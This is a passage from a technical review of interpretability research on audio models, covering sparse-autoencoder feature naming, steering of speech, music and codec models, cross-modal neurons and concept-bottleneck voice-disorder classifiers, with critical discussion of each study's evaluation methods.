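The detection test used all 668 mixed features from layer 20 and the same number of text and audio features. Gemini named each feature from its five strongest examples, then rated from 0 to 10 how well the name fitted weaker examples of that feature and examples of other features. The AUROC is the probability that an example of the feature gets a higher rating than an example of another feature, and guessing gives 0.5.

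| Kind of feature | AUROC at layer 20 | Range across the tested layers |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.921 | 0.90–0.94 |
| Audio | 0.653 | 0.65–0.72 |
| Mixed | 0.558 | 0.53–0.69 |

Some individual audio and mixed features did much better. A feature for the sound "k" scored 1.00, and so did two mixed features, one for stuttering in transcripts and recordings and one for the word "middle" in text and speech. A feature for laughter scored 0.75. But a typical mixed feature's name was barely more useful than guessing.

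The low scores could have several causes. The researchers found that many mixed features look polysemantic, in which case no short name would fit. A feature could also have a clear meaning that Gemini fails to recognise in one-second clips, or one that fits the five strongest examples but not the weaker ones. The scores alone can't distinguish these causes, and each needs a different remedy.

### When one model writes the names and checks them

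The researchers acknowledge that their evaluation is circular because Gemini both writes and scores the names. If Gemini regularly mistakes microphone hiss for a breathy voice, it might name a hiss feature "breathy voice" and then find breathy voices in the test clips with the same hiss. The name would score well even though a person would hear nothing breathy in the clips. Using the same model for both steps hides consistent mistakes like this one, though not random ones. Names for text features are less exposed to this problem because anyone can check whether a passage contains the word "British".

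In *Discovering Interpretable Acoustic Features in Autoregressive Voice-Cloning TTS Models*, Diwan, Harwath and Choi (2026) studied a similar model and used people as an additional check. Their main model, Qwen3-TTS, imitates a voice from a few seconds of speech. They gave Gemini 3.5 Flash five utterances that strongly activate a feature and five that don't, and asked it what distinguishes the two groups. Whole utterances give the labeller enough sound to recognise, but they don't show when the feature was active.

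Each name had to pass three automatic tests. In the coherence test, Gemini had to pick out the one clip that didn't activate the feature from ten that did. In the fit test, it had to decide whether the name described new clips. The stability test compared the name with names from further attempts, some of which used different clips. Diwan and colleagues also ran these tests on random directions and on principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. The table covers 500 directions of each kind from layer 19.

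| Directions | Coherence | Fit | Stability | Passed all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.41 | 92 |
| Random directions | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 17 |
| Principal components | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 1 |
| Guessing | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.38 | – |

Random directions did almost as well as SAE features on fit, the test most like detection scoring. A score modestly above chance is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found a concept, since utterances at one end of almost any direction may have something audible in common. The CosyVoice3 study has no comparison with random directions, so it's unclear how much of the 0.653 score for audio features is due to the SAE.

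In the human check, crowdworkers judged whether names fitted particular clips. They were right 64.4 percent of the time for 50 features that had passed the automatic tests and 51.0 percent of the time for 50 that had failed. Guessing would give 50 percent, so the automatic tests do pick out better names. People still found the successful names harder to apply than Gemini did, since Gemini had to be right at least 75 percent of the time for a name to pass. Distracted listeners may explain part of the difference, and Gemini may also use cues that people don't notice.

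After the remaining features were tested, a total of 684 had passed, about a fifth of those with enough examples. Most of the 92 in the first sample describe types of voice, such as deep male narration. Features active for only a few types of speaker made up 19.5 percent of the features tested but 63.7 percent of those that passed. Diwan and colleagues suggest two explanations: a voice-cloning model needs many features for voices, and Gemini may recognise and describe voices more easily than other properties. If the second is right, the vocabulary partly reflects which properties Gemini can recognise and describe well.

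### Steering that works without a confirmed name

Audio names were hard to verify in CosyVoice3, but steering three features from layer 20 was very effective. The researchers generated speech for 10 texts in 40 voices and measured it with separate audio classifiers, so the steering results don't depend on Gemini's judgement.

| Name of the feature | What was measured | Lowered (−50) | Unchanged | Raised (+50, or +60 for laughter) |
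|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laughter-like vocal events | Probability of laughter | – | 0.015 | 0.791 |
| Speaker-gender cues | Probability of a male voice | 0.944 | 0.629 | 0.063 |
| Speech-rate variation | Seconds of voiced speech | 10.57 | 3.96 | 2.75 |

The researchers report that changing the speech rate did not change what the voice said. These effects are large, and anyone could use them to control a synthetic voice, whatever the features are called.

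The steering results are much weaker as evidence for the features' names. The researchers used classifiers to find candidate features related to each property, then steered a few samples and measured the results; they didn't pick the features by name. Features chosen partly because they steer well will naturally steer well in the final test. The study also gives no individual detection scores for the three steered features, and the laughter feature that scored 0.75 is not the one they steered.

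The steering was also very strong. A strength of 60 adds 60 times the feature's activation scale to its value. If that scale is close to the feature's usual value when active, the model would never produce such activations on its own. A strength of −50 probably pushes the feature far below zero, although SAE values are normally not negative. The male voices would then come from reversing the feature's direction, and the reversed direction need not represent the opposite of what the feature normally represents.

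Another result suggests that no single feature contains everything the model computes about laughter. A classifier using all the SAE features at layer 20 distinguished laughter from neutral speech perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000. A classifier using only the feature with the largest weight reached 0.695. The best single feature at layer 16 reached 0.929, so the low single-feature score may be specific to layer 20.

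Detection scores test what activates a feature, while steering tests its effect on the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found that features in the Gemma 2 text models rarely have both a high input score and a high output score. For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens that its direction promotes most. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that appear on this list. The output score measures how much more likely the listed tokens become when the feature is amplified.

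One feature was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score close to 0. Steering strongly with it made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". Another feature had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and strengthening this feature made the model write about a girl whose hair was a mess. Features in early layers mostly had high input scores, while those in late layers mostly had high output scores. Keeping only features with high output scores improved steering two- to threefold.

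Diwan and colleagues found a similar mismatch in speech. They tested 55 properties that software can measure, such as pitch and loudness, in six text-to-speech models. For each property, they chose the two SAE features that best separated utterances with and without it, then steered those features. The rank correlation between how well a pair of features predicted a property and how well it steered that property was only about 0.2 in Qwen3-TTS, and about zero in two models from the Fish family. For example, two features in Qwen3-TTS could predict an utterance's length, but steering them barely changed it.

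Only 1 in 500 principal components passed the naming tests, yet pairs of them steered Qwen3-TTS and the Fish models about as well as pairs of SAE features, though with more side effects. A direction can therefore be useful for control even if no name fits the recordings that activate it. So the steering results for CosyVoice3 don't show whether the laughter feature is active whenever the model produces laughter, what else activates it, or whether the model can produce laughter without it. Removing the feature while CosyVoice3 reads a text that normally produces laughter would test whether the feature is necessary.

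### Neurons shared by sound and text

Starting from written words is one way to avoid naming mixed features from clips. Lin, Yang and colleagues did this in *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026) for emotions, genders, languages and animal sounds in three audio language models. For "angry", they ran recordings of angry voices through a model, then separately ran sentences such as "The speaker feels angry." For both the recordings and the sentences, they listed the neurons that were unusually active compared with the other emotions. Neurons on both lists may represent a concept shared by sound and text.

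For emotion, gender and language, whether a recording and a sentence had the same label explained less than 2 percent of the variation in the similarity of their complete activation vectors. The lists of neurons showed a much clearer connection, with matching lists overlapping more than mismatched ones in every case that had enough labels to test. Shared concepts seem to exist in these models, so the poor names of mixed features in CosyVoice3 don't show that it lacks them.

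Lin and colleagues then steered the shared neurons using text alone. To move a model's answer from "sad" to "happy", they took the difference in activations between sentences about happy and sad speakers and added it to the shared neurons while the model processed a recording of a sad voice. For 42 of 72 combinations of model and label, this raised the share of intended answers significantly more than steering random sets of neurons did. Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3 accounted for 35 of the 42. The third model, DeSTA2.5-Audio, also receives a transcript, which may have kept some answers from changing.

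This test is harder to pass by accident than one in which a labeller judges its own names, because the concept comes from text and the test uses sound. But steering may change the answer without changing what the model has detected in the recording. With steering, Qwen2.5-Omni answered "happy" for every silent recording, compared with 20 percent without steering and 45 percent with the most effective random set of neurons. The steered neurons can evidently produce the word without any matching sound.

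Removing the shared neurons for a task damaged performance on that task before unrelated ones in all eight comparisons for Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3, and in two of four for DeSTA2.5-Audio. In Qwen2.5-Omni, this required removing less than 1 percent of the neurons. The test removed the neurons for a whole task, such as recognising emotion, so it doesn't confirm that any particular neuron is named correctly. *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found that deactivating neurons selected for a single emotion mostly harmed recognition of that emotion and largely spared the others.

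A model can also represent a property without using it much. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) studies tone of voice in four audio language models. It trains SAEs at the position where the model is about to answer, and chooses features to edit by their estimated effect on the answer rather than by which recordings activate them. This helps find features that affect the output, though their names would still need to be checked against recordings.

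### Reading sound tokens as words

Some researchers read the activations at sound tokens through the model's own vocabulary, without a labeller. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?*, applied the logit lens to Qwen3-Omni. In a recording that accompanied a question about which president had to resign, the top-ranked words at different sound tokens included "water", "gate", "scandal" and "Nixon". The model's own transcript of the recording was garbled and contained none of these words. Fan and colleagues caution that their absence from the transcript doesn't prove nobody said them.

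"Nixon" was one of the printed answers, so the word could in principle have come from the text. However, the sound tokens come before the question, and later tokens can't affect earlier ones in this kind of model. Fan and colleagues also kept the question fixed and replaced the recording with another clip or with silence. Starting about 12 percent of the way through the network, the answer was easier to read with the real recording than with the replacements. This control would be useful for any feature in a shared stream, because it shows whether the sound or the text caused the activation.

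A sound token too short for a person to recognise can still be readable in this way, because by the middle layers its activations also reflect earlier parts of the recording. But only 4 to 30 percent of sound tokens carried the relevant concept, and a randomly chosen one often gave nonsense. Fan and colleagues therefore report the best rank over many tokens and layers, which would make almost any word look more prominent. As a check, they searched ten clips for unrelated words such as "banana", which filled only 0.12 percent of the places they examined, while the correct concept filled 1 to 34 percent. They describe their account as qualitative, and many of its examples are hand-picked.

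More than a third of the top-ranked words were Chinese, although the recordings and questions were in English. Fan and colleagues take this as a sign that the model represents concepts independently of language. The Chinese word for "music" ranked first in 30 percent of music clips but only 6 percent of others, so it wasn't just a common token. In *From Attention to Semantics*, Sun, Lv and colleagues (2026) instead regard Chinese words in an English context as one sign that vocabulary readings of sound tokens are often incoherent. They worked with other models, so both groups may be right about the ones they studied.

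Their alternative compares the activations at a sound token with those that the same language model computes for words in written captions, and retrieves the closest captions. They use it to detect when a model describes sounds that are not in the recording. In one example, Audio Flamingo 3 correctly reported flowing water but also reported a bleating goat that was not there. For each sound, they retrieved the captions closest to the sound tokens that received the most attention while the model wrote its description. The captions supported the description of water, but for the goat they suggested a different sound.

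Silencing the parts of the recording linked to the goat removed the goat from the model's new description, but it also removed the water. The full method therefore protects the sound tokens linked to events that it classifies as real, based on a count of how many of the tokens have matching captions. The audio language model's own text component extracts the events and classifies the captions, so a consistent mistake in how it classifies sounds could affect both sides of the comparison.

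## Music generators and audio codecs

Captions can describe a barking dog or a sad voice, but listeners recognise many patterns in music that they have no word for. SAEs have found thousands of features in music generators, and researchers have tried to name them with tags and musical relations. Codecs are networks that compress sound into the vectors or tokens that many generators produce. For codec features, researchers mostly use physical measurements or facts about the speaker instead of written names.

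### 4,697 features from MusicGen

Singh, Cherep and Maes (2025), in *Discovering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models*, studied a large and a small version of MusicGen, Meta's text-to-music model. They ran about 160,000 clips, most about ten seconds long, through each version and recorded the activations at five depths. They gave the models no text, so that the features would reflect how MusicGen organises music rather than how it follows instructions. At each depth they trained four SAEs of different sizes and sparsity.

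The researchers kept a feature only if it was active in 1 to 25 percent of the validation clips. They expected more common features to be diffuse or polysemantic, and rarer ones offer too few examples to interpret. This filter may also remove some of the most basic musical concepts. A clip counts even if the feature is active for just one token, which lasts about 20 milliseconds. For example, if more than a quarter of the clips contain drums, the filter would remove a feature that detects drums perfectly.

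The table shows how many features survived in the large model.

| Features in the SAE | Active at once | Layer 2 | Layer 12 | Layer 24 | Layer 36 | Layer 46 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 32 | 12 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 65,536 | 32 | 30 | 117 | 149 | 135 | 71 |
| 8,192 | 100 | 407 | 109 | 147 | 28 | 25 |
| 65,536 | 100 | 2,344 | 222 | 412 | 131 | 177 |

The small model added only 170 features, for a total of 4,697. Half of the vocabulary comes from a single SAE at layer 2, although the automatic names generally fitted better in the later layers of the large model. Some features appeared in several SAEs. For example, three of the four SAEs at layer 36 had a feature for distorted rock.

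### Eighteen hours of listening

Singh and colleagues estimate how long a person would need to name the features of one large SAE. If 1 percent of its 65,536 features survive and each has ten clips of ten seconds, the clips last

$$655 \times 10 \times 10 \approx 65{,}500 \text{ seconds} \approx 18.2 \text{ hours}$$

The estimate doesn't include time for thinking or replaying a clip. It was also too low for the most productive SAE, whose 2,344 features would take 65 hours. All 4,697 features would take 130 hours, and many of them need a listener with musical training. Naming the whole set therefore requires automating most of the work.

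Singh and colleagues labelled features automatically in two ways. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a multimodal model from Google, a feature's ten most activating clips joined together, and it generated a name and description. They also used Essentia, a music analysis library, to produce tags from pretrained classifiers for genre, mood and instruments. CLAP then scored how well each label matched the clips, and Essentia's tags scored higher on the whole.

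People also found Essentia's tags more convincing. Each of 80 participants heard three clips for each of ten features, chose the best of the proposed labels and rated their confidence in it. Average confidence was 3.96 out of 5 for Essentia and 3.19 for Gemini. The study had 400 features and 40 participants for each labeller, so apparently only one person judged each feature. It reports no rate of agreement between listeners, and one can't be calculated with this design.

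Listeners can be certain of a name that is too broad, so their confidence is weaker evidence than agreement. If the test had also included labels written for other features, it would have been harder to pass with a vague name.

The choice of labeller also depended on CLAP. Gemini 1.5 Flash was the oldest of the four Gemini models that Singh and colleagues compared, yet its labels had the highest CLAP scores. It may be the best of the four at describing music, or CLAP may give higher scores to the kind of label it produces.

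### Steering towards the examples

To test whether the features affect the output, Singh and colleagues generated music from the prompt "Simple melody" with and without steering. They counted steering as successful if it made the music more similar to the feature's top clips, as measured by CLAP. Steering succeeded for 268 of 1,071 features (25 percent), with rates ranging from 15.3 to 35.1 percent across six SAEs. They say they only wanted to establish that some features can be steered.

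A listening test supports that modest claim. Ten people each heard ten sets of clips made with the 50 most steerable features. Each set had an example of the target, the unsteered music, the music steered toward the target and music steered equally strongly in a random direction. Listeners picked the version steered toward the target as the best match for the example 66 times out of 100, and each of the other two 17 times. Faisal and colleagues did not include a random-direction control when they steered Qwen2-Audio.

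The listeners matched sounds with sounds, so the result is no evidence for the names, as with the steering of Whisper.

### Coherent features without a name

Many features match familiar categories, such as taiko drums, baroque harpsichord and rock guitar solos. Singh and colleagues also describe features whose clips clearly sound alike but don't fit an established term. One responds to assorted electronic beeps, another to one instrument holding one note, and a third to wavering bell-like sounds. A fourth responds to romantic pop played on a computer-controlled piano, apparently because of its rigid timing and even loudness.

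These descriptions show that a pattern can lack a name in music theory and still be easy to put into words. Other patterns may be hard to describe even with a short phrase. Giving such a feature the nearest available word is probably the worst option for a human-readable vocabulary. A tag classifier might well call the fourth feature "piano", and listeners would agree, since all its clips contain a piano. But someone reading the vocabulary would wrongly expect the feature to respond to a concert recording of Chopin too. Using the label "a man is speaking" for a feature that responds to the syllable "ba" is the same mistake.

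Some of the hand-written names have a similar weakness. The website for the published version of the study, *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models* (Singh, Cherep and Maes, 2026), includes "non-Western percussion" among its examples. The name rules out Western percussion but gives little idea of what the drums sound like.

It is better to list unnamed features as unnamed, and define each with a few clips, than to leave them out. Omitting them would keep the vocabulary tidy but make its descriptions misleading, because the model may rely on those features. TCAV already defines its concepts by examples, and musicians often explain a sound by playing it. The drawback is that words alone can no longer fully describe the model's state, so anyone who wants to understand it has to listen to the clips.

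Naming such patterns later has a precedent. In an appendix, Singh and colleagues cite Robert Gjerdingen's argument that eighteenth-century composers learned stock musical phrases through practice, long before theorists described them. They suggest treating the discovered features in the same way, as hypotheses about musical structure that later research may refine or reject.

First, though, someone has to check that the pattern is real. The researchers picked these examples and judged by ear that the clips belong together, and people can hear similarities in almost any group of sounds. Diwan and colleagues used a coherence test for speech in which the task is to find the one clip that doesn't belong. The test doesn't require a name for the pattern, so human listeners could try it on the beeps or the wavering bells.

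### Naming features by their place in a ring

An unnamed feature may also get a name from its relation to other features. Lin and Xia (2026), in *From Isolated Feature to Orbits*, use the fact that shifting a C major chord up by a semitone, the smallest step on a piano, gives a C sharp major chord, and that twelve such shifts lead back to C major. If an SAE has a feature for each of these twelve chords, naming one feature should be enough to name the other eleven.

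Their method trains three SAEs on the same music at three pitches, a semitone apart. The SAEs have to use the same feature numbers at the same moments. If feature 7 in the first SAE responds to C major, feature 7 in the second should therefore respond to C sharp major. To find the feature for C sharp major in the first SAE, the method looks for the most similar decoder direction:

$$\mathrm{next}(i) = \arg\max_j \cos\left(w_i^{(1)},\, w_j^{(0)}\right)$$

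Here w⁽⁰⁾ and w⁽¹⁾ are the decoder directions of the first and second SAEs. The third SAE allows the same comparison in the other direction. Following these links from feature to feature sometimes leads back to the starting feature after twelve steps, forming a ring.

Lin and Xia applied this to MuQ and MusicFM, two networks that analyse music, and found rings for major and minor chords in both. On a collection of pop songs, the rings in MuQ, whose names were based on a handful of examples, identified the chord's root note for 80.0 percent of the music, compared with 84.3 percent for a specialised chord recogniser trained on labelled recordings.

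MuQ also contained a previously unreported ring of features. In a song in B flat major, one of these features was active during E flat chords and inactive during the others. The E flat chord is the subdominant in that key, meaning it is built on the fourth note of the scale. The ring behaved similarly in other major keys, and in a minor key it followed the major key that uses the same notes. Counting each such pair of keys as one, the ring identified the key of 50 to 57 percent of songs in three collections, slightly better than a supervised linear classifier.

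Music theory has a word for this concept, but a researcher looking for a representation of musical key would naturally have started with the home chord. A linear classifier could weakly detect the home chord in MuQ's activations, but no ring of SAE features represented it. Lin and Xia suggest that the classifier detected it by combining information about other chords.

The method only helps with features that change in a known way. Shifting the pitch doesn't change the rhythm or the instrument, so a feature for either one links only to itself and can't be named from its neighbours. The method would not help with the electronic beeps. Lin and Xia also acknowledge that rings of twelve may result partly from using a semitone as the step.

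### Clean examples for a named concept

When a concept already has a name, the difficulty is finding recordings that isolate it. TCAV needs one set of clips with the concept and one without, and music collections rarely provide such sets. *ConceptCaps* (Sienkiewicz, Neumann and Modrzejewski, 2026) notes that tags tend to be sparse, noisy or badly defined, which makes TCAV scores unreliable and hard to interpret.

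Random mislabelling makes the two sets of examples more alike, so chance differences have more influence on the concept vector. Scores then vary from one training run to the next, and a concept that matters may fail the significance test.

Systematic noise is more dangerous. Suppose a network represents each clip by two numbers, one for acoustic guitar and one for slowness. All the clips in the "acoustic guitar" set contain a guitar and 80 percent are slow, while none of the clips in the other set contain one and 20 percent are slow. The difference between the averages is (1, 0.6), or about (0.86, 0.51) at unit length. Take this as the concept vector, and suppose that the score for country music depends only on slowness, with a gradient of (0, 1). Then

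$$S(x) = (0, 1) \cdot (0.86, 0.51) = 0.51$$

for every clip. Because TCAV counts only how often S is positive, "acoustic guitar" gets the maximum score of 1 for country music, although the network ignores guitars. Repeating the training wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the vector would be tilted the same way each time. If half of the clips in both sets were slow, the vector would be (1, 0) and S would be zero.

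ConceptCaps attempts to provide better sets. Sienkiewicz and colleagues reduced an existing collection of 5,521 described clips to 1,890 with clear tags, and organised the tags into 200 attributes. A small generative network learned which attributes occur together, so it could propose new combinations without contradictions like "quiet death metal". A language model turned each combination into a description, and MusicGen turned the description into a 30-second clip. The resulting dataset contains 21,433 clips with known attributes, totalling 178 hours of music.

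Sienkiewicz and colleagues then tested a genre classifier with 80 percent accuracy. Slow tempo had a TCAV score of about 0.8 for classical music and a low score for metal. Acoustic guitar scored about 0.9 for country, and electric guitar was important for rock and metal but not for classical music. These scores are plausible because they match what a musician would expect, but a contaminated guitar vector could also score highly for country. They don't report scores from noisy sets for comparison, so it is unclear how much the cleaner examples helped.

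Realistic combinations also have a disadvantage. If acoustic guitars occur mostly in slow music in the original collection, the generative network will learn to pair them with slow music too. Researchers can correct for this by choosing balanced sets, as Sienkiewicz and colleagues did, and the explicit labels make that much easier. But the unusual combinations that the network tends not to generate would be some of the most useful examples for separating two concepts.

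The labels also describe the prompts given to MusicGen, which may not match the music it generated. Singing is the clearest case, since some clips are labeled with vocal attributes but the generated music contains no voices. A concept vector for "female vocals" trained on these clips would therefore have to represent something else. Listening to even a few dozen clips per attribute would catch errors like this, and Sienkiewicz and colleagues suggest human review as a future step.

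### Measurements instead of written names

A codec has an encoder that compresses sound into a series of short vectors and a decoder that turns them back into sound. Each vector represents too brief a sound to name by ear, so Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*, linked SAE features to properties that software can measure. They used about 31 hours of singing, chorales, drums, guitar and piano, and three compression networks: EnCodec, WavTokenizer and the one used by the song generator DiffRhythm.

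They divided pitch into 66 notes, and loudness and brightness (again the centre of the frequency spectrum) into 20 levels each. For each property, a linear classifier predicts the level from the SAE features f:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wf + b)$$

A feature's contribution to a note or level is its value multiplied by its weight in W. To steer a sound towards the note C5, Paek and colleagues multiply the weights for C5 by a chosen strength, add them to the features, and decode the result.

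The classifiers found the right note 75 to 87 percent of the time. Accuracy for loudness was 56 to 63 percent with EnCodec and 17 to 49 percent with the other two. Accuracy for brightness was 17 to 46 percent. In a published example, steering changed the intended property of a chord and left its other properties largely unchanged.

A measured name has an exact meaning, so nobody has to judge whether a clip "sounds like" C5, and no captioning model can introduce mistakes. The same software can check whether steering worked. Measurements can also describe unfinished sound. DiffRhythm turns noise into a song over 32 steps, and Paek and colleagues found that pitch approached its final state first, around step 21, followed by brightness and then loudness. This order may partly reflect the classifiers' errors, since the loudness classifier was right less than half the time on this network.

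Most of what people would want to say about music gets lost. Paek and colleagues call brightness a simplified proxy for timbre, the quality that distinguishes one instrument from another. A trumpet and a violin playing equally bright notes would get the same description. "Sad", "baroque" and "badly recorded" have no agreed unit of measurement.

The pitch tracker's exact values can also be meaningless, because it tracks only one note at a time, and a third of the audio consisted of four-part chorales and a quarter of drums. Any single note it assigned to a chord or a drum roll would be largely arbitrary.

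The names belong to weighted sums of features, and the individual features remain unnamed. A feature may contribute to several notes and to loudness. *Closing the Loop* (2026) reports similar overlap in a model that generates written notes, where 52 percent of SAE features were common to pitch and duration. Paek and colleagues don't say how well their classifiers would do on the codec's original vectors, so the SAE may not be necessary for reading pitch.

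### Is EnCodec sparse enough?

Aparin and colleagues had left EnCodec out for lack of sparsity, and the results of Paek and colleagues help explain why. In their EnCodec SAEs, between 55 and 95 percent of features were inactive at a time, compared with 99.3 to 99.9 percent for WavTokenizer. Their sparsest EnCodec SAE had 16,384 features, of which about 820 were active at a time. That is more than six times the 128 numbers in the EnCodec vector that the features are supposed to describe more simply.

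Paek and colleagues could use far more active features than the 50 or so that Aparin and colleagues allowed, because a classifier can easily add up 820 values. Both choices were reasonable for their purposes, since a person can't read that many names for every fraction of a second.

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how making features sparse affects accent classification. They averaged a codec's vectors over each recording and trained a classifier on the averages to distinguish American from British accents. They then trained the same kind of classifier on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features and calculated the change in F1. At the strictest sparsity setting, the number of active features was 5 percent of the size of the codec's vector.

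The table gives the F1 score on the original vectors in percent and the change in percentage points, as a range over four SAE sizes. "Positions only" means the classifier received the list of active features but not their strengths. "Strengths only" means it received the strengths in descending order, but not the features they belonged to.

| Codec | F1, original vectors | Change, SAE features | Change, positions only | Change, strengths only |
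|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec, 6 kbps | 80.2 | −15.6 to −20.4 | −19.2 to −45.1 | −19.6 to −25.8 |
| DAC | 79.7 | −3.4 to −9.5 | −9.8 to −12.0 | −3.3 to −5.1 |
| Mimi | 88.8 | −6.4 to −9.7 | −8.1 to −10.5 | −19.0 to −38.9 |
| SpeechTokenizer | 92.4 | −4.5 to −6.3 | −6.8 to −7.2 | −23.6 to −29.4 |

EnCodec loses far more than the others. The comparison is somewhat unfair, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, because EnCodec has only 7 active features (5 percent of 128), while DAC and SpeechTokenizer have 52. But the difference in active features can't fully explain the loss, since a version of EnCodec that compresses sound to 1.5 kbps also has 7 and loses only 7.1 to 9.7 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that accent is easier to separate when a codec uses fewer sets of codes.

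The last two columns help show whether feature names could explain the classifier's answer. In Mimi and SpeechTokenizer, which learned partly by imitating speech networks such as HuBERT, knowing which features are active is nearly enough to recognise the accent, so names for those features could explain the answer. In DAC, the classifier does at least as well when given only the features' strengths, without knowing which features they belong to, so no set of names could explain its answer. The DAC answer may not depend on accent at all, because the recordings come from eleven datasets, and American and British speakers may have been recorded differently.

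### Changing a speaker's accent, age and gender

In a follow-up with the same main title, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) steered the features of five codecs and listened to the result with automatic classifiers. The names of the concepts came from what speakers had reported about themselves. To find features for "female" and "male", for example, they compared how often each feature was active in the two groups:

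$$s_i = \frac{r_i^{\text{female}} - r_i^{\text{male}}}{r_i^{\text{female}} + r_i^{\text{male}} + c}$$

Here r is the average number of active frames per recording, and the constant c keeps rarely active features from ranking high. They took the 30 features at each end of the ranking. To make a female voice sound male, they set the active "male" features to α and the active "female" features to −α.

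Gender was the easiest to change. The estimated probability of a female voice fell close to zero for female speakers in all five codecs, and rose close to one for male speakers in three. Steering made older speakers sound younger in every codec, but it was unreliable at making young speakers sound older, and in EnCodec it failed to do so at every strength. Accents also shifted, though stronger steering often had no further effect or reversed the change. In Mimi, random features had much smaller effects than the selected ones, so the selected features carry information about the speaker.

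Some of the change seems to come from erasing information. At α = 0, the method sets both groups of features to zero, so the edit is the same in both directions. Yet this edit alone sharply lowered the probability of a female voice for female speakers in all five codecs, and made older speakers sound younger in four. The classifiers may favour certain answers when the relevant information is missing.

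Sound quality also affects their estimates. Passing young speakers' recordings through EnCodec, without an SAE, raised the speakers' average estimated age from 27.8 to 36.7 years. Steering generally made the words harder to recognise and lowered the estimated speech quality, so damage to the sound could account for part of the apparent change in age or accent. Wang and colleagues conclude that the features don't fully separate these traits from the rest of the speech. Human listeners could help establish whether a steered voice sounds older or just lower in quality.

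## Speech classifiers that judge voice and emotion through named properties

Doctors and speech therapists describe voices with words such as "rough", "breathy" and "strained". A speech classifier can use these words as a concept bottleneck, as Koh and colleagues' x-ray model did with bone spurs. The hard part is getting reliable scores for these words to train on. Researchers have taken scores from doctors' notes, an audio language model and software that measures sound.

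### Nine concepts from doctors' notes

Ghia, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025), in *A Concept-based approach to Voice Disorder Detection*, built a bottleneck that distinguishes healthy from disordered voices. They had recordings of 513 Italian patients reading five sentences aloud, but could use only the 385 whose doctors had written notes (134 with healthy voices and 251 with disorders).

Gemini extracted 14 properties from the notes. It made 20 mistakes, about 2 percent of the labels, on 69 files that the researchers had also labelled by hand. On the advice of medical experts, the researchers dropped properties that only a physical examination can reveal, such as the colour of the mucous membrane. This left nine yes-or-no concepts for the network to predict from sound: four grades of dysphonia (an impaired voice) from absent to severe, roughness, breathiness, strain, weakness, and diplophonia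 (producing two pitches at once). The patient provides five more facts, including gender and smoking, which go straight to the final classifier.

HuBERT turns the recording into an embedding, from which one group of layers predicts the nine concepts. Another group predicts from the concepts and the patient's facts whether the voice is disordered. Both learn together from a joint loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + 0.9\sum_{j=1}^{9}\mathcal{L}_j$$

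The first term measures the error in the final answer, and each term in the sum measures the error in one concept. With a small weight on the concepts, the network could improve its answers by using "roughness" to mean something closer to "disordered". The large weight heavily penalizes that change. For the first two rounds of training, the network learned only the concepts.

The table gives the results in percent, averaged over ten divisions of the patients into training and test groups.

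| Model | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | Task F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT without concepts | – | 91.3 | 90.9 |
| Concept scores | 84.4 | 87.8 | 85.7 |
| Concept embeddings | 84.5 | 87.3 | 86.0 |
| Classifier given the true concepts | – | 90.5 | 89.5 |

The bottleneck lowers accuracy by about 3.6 percentage points, or 14 of the 385 patients. A classifier that receives the true concepts from the notes does almost as well as unrestricted HuBERT, so most of the loss seems to come from concepts the network gets wrong rather than concepts missing from the list. Supplying the true concepts is also the closest the study comes to testing corrections, because Ghia and colleagues don't report what happens when a doctor changes a single concept for a particular patient.

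A concept accuracy of 84 percent is less impressive than it looks. The four grades of dysphonia exclude one another, so a network that always answered "no" to all four would be right 75 percent of the time on them. "Dysphonia absent" also nearly restates the question the classifier has to answer, as "overall restaurant quality" does for star ratings. Gemini had to answer "no" for most properties when the notes didn't mention them, so a "no" for breathiness can mean that the doctor heard none or just didn't write it down. The "unknown" value of Tan and colleagues would have distinguished these two cases.

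### A vector for each concept

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, designed concept embeddings for tasks where the list of concepts is incomplete. For each concept, the network computes two vectors from the input, c⁺ for the concept being present and c⁻ for its being absent. It also estimates the probability p that the concept is present, and passes on a mixture:

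$$\hat{c} = p\,c^{+} + (1-p)\,c^{-}$$

Suppose the network gives "roughness" a probability p of 0.1, but a doctor can hear that the voice is rough. The doctor sets p to 1, which replaces a mixture of mostly c⁻ with c⁺ alone. Training randomly replaces p with the true value about a quarter of the time so that the final classifier learns to respond to such corrections.

The extra numbers can improve accuracy. On a set of celebrity photographs with only six concepts for 256 classes, concept embeddings were about 5 percentage points more accurate than a network trained without concepts. But the extra numbers also leave more room for leakage. In the voice detector, each vector has 16 numbers, so nine concepts pass on 144 numbers instead of nine. Both of a concept's vectors depend on the recording, so two patients with rough voices can have different vectors for "rough". The difference could contain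 anything that helps with the diagnosis, such as the patient's age or the clinic's microphone. Correcting the concept swaps one vector for the other, but the new vector comes from the same recording and can contain the same extra information.

Experiments on bird photographs provide evidence that this happens. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, point out that concept embedding models stay about as accurate when trained with up to 90 percent of the bird concepts removed. The remaining vectors apparently carry the missing concepts' information. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also found that a few wrong corrections did little harm, and suggest that the wrong vectors still carry useful information about the task. They count this as robustness to human error, but it is a bad sign for someone who wants to know whether the model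 relies on a concept, because the model's answer should change when the concept does.

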